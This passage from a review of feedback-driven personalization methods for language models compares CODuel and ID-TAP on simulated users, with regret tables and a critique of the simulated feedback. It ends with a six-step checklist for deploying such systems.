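Other people's preferences can also be a poor guide to the current student's. CODuel therefore compares the shared model with one that learns only from the current student, by having both predict each choice before the student makes it. It uses the shared model only after at least eight sessions, and only while that model's past predictions have been more accurate. In simulations where users had nothing in common, sharing without this check made regret 13 percent higher than learning from each user separately.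 With the check, there was no clear difference in regret between sharing and learning separately.

Puech and colleagues count the loss from both answers shown, since the student has to read both. They subtract the loss that is unavoidable because the two answers must differ. The table shows what percentage of the remaining regret each method removed, compared with random pairs, for 350 simulated student sessions:

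| Students | Each student alone | Best earlier method | CODuel | Best linear rule in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight new profiles | 30 | 33 | 48 | 85 |
| 350 combinations of traits | 27 | 38 | 44 | 81 |
| The same, with personal quirks | 28 | 38 | 46 | 82 |

The benefit of sharing grew as more students arrived. Compared with no sharing, CODuel's regret was 14 to 16 percent lower in the first quarter of sessions and 27 to 31 percent lower in the last. A rule for choosing informative pairs of personas did almost no better than showing the two with the highest estimates.

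A language model simulated the students and made all the choices. On 204 comparisons, it agreed with two of the paper's authors 74.0 and 73.0 percent of the time, and they agreed with each other 69.6 percent of the time. So the model is about as good as a second person at guessing what a described student would like. It is unknown whether real students' tastes are as similar to each other as those of the simulated students. Puech and colleagues also point out that the style students prefer may not be the one that helps them learn.

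### Choosing among personas without token probabilities

CODuel steers only by choosing a prompt, so it works through an interface that returns only text. *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (Mao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), also published in October, presents ID-TAP, which works through the same kind of interface. ID-TAP chooses among 400 personas that a language model writes from the user's history, and it asks for ten comparisons per question.

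In each comparison, ID-TAP pairs the persona that a neural network currently ranks highest with a challenger. It favors challengers whose estimated utility is close to the leader's and whose comparison with the leader would be informative. To estimate how informative a comparison would be, ID-TAP simulates a win and a loss for each of the 399 possible challengers and refits a simple Bradley–Terry model each time. It then picks the challenger with the lowest ratio of squared utility gap to expected information. Comparisons from similar earlier questions provide a starting point.

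On seven sets of tasks, ID-TAP's final responses beat a response written without persona selection in 83.6 percent of comparisons, against 79.3 percent for the best other method. Choosing challengers cleverly explains little of the result. On three sets of tasks, ID-TAP scored 0.783, 0.664 and 0.629 on a normalised measure of overlap with a reference text, while a version with random challengers scored 0.778, 0.644 and 0.618. The other methods often picked the same challengers again, so with 400 personas, trying new ones may account for most of the benefit.

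The simulated feedback in that experiment is also hard to interpret. The simulated user chooses between responses according to the Bradley–Terry model, and each response's score is its overlap with the reference, from 0 to 1. A response that scores 0.05 higher than another wins only 51.2 percent of the time, and it would take about 6,400 comparisons to distinguish this reliably from a coin toss. Either the experiment used a different scale from the printed formula, or much of the gain came from something other than the feedback. The other experiments, in which a language model compared responses with the reference, don't have this problem.

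The burden on users is a bigger obstacle. A user who makes ten comparisons reads up to 20 drafts before getting an answer. Mao and colleagues tested only simulated users, so they didn't measure whether real people would tolerate this much reading.

### A deployment checklist

1. **Choose the feedback.** Ask users to describe what they want first, and try the description as an ordinary prompt. If the effect is too weak and token probabilities are available, amplify it as Amulet does. Use pairwise choices for tastes that people recognise but can't describe, and step feedback wherever software can check a step. Record whether users skip comparisons, since those who answer may not be typical.

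2. **Limit the candidates.** T-POP did best with 20 to 40 candidate tokens per response, scoring 0.659 and 0.656. It scored 0.642 with 10 and 0.633 with 80. For personas, start with a few that produce clearly different answers. Six personas form 15 pairs, which one user could compare in a few weeks, but 400 form 79,800.

3. **Provide a warm start.** Begin with the user's description or a default that most users like. Add data from other users only if it predicts new users' choices better than learning from each user alone, and keep checking this as CODuel does. Look at the first ten responses or tool calls before launch, because a starting point that seems sensible on paper can still call film tools to shorten a link.

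4. **Decide how much exploration users will tolerate.** Count every response they have to read, including the exploratory ones. Showing a pair for one question in five gives 20 comparisons over 100 questions, about the number that produced most of T-POP's gain. Apply the same safety and accuracy checks to both responses. An agent should explore only with actions that it can undo, such as searches, and never by sending messages or deleting files.

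5. **Use an independent judge.** As in choosing the steering strength, the judge should have played no part in the feedback. Include the prompted model as a baseline, and train one version on shuffled choices. If it improves nearly as much as the real one, the system isn't learning mainly from its users.

6. **Decide when to stop learning.** Have the system predict each choice before it sees the answer, and track how often it is right. With 20 choices from one user, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so pool the results of many users to choose a stopping point. T-POP's peak at 40 to 60 choices is a reasonable first guess. After that, freeze the reward model and keep asking for an occasional comparison. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* lists changing rewards as a separate kind of bandit environment, with different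 achievable guarantees. If predictions get worse, the user's taste has probably changed, and the system should resume learning with more weight on recent choices.
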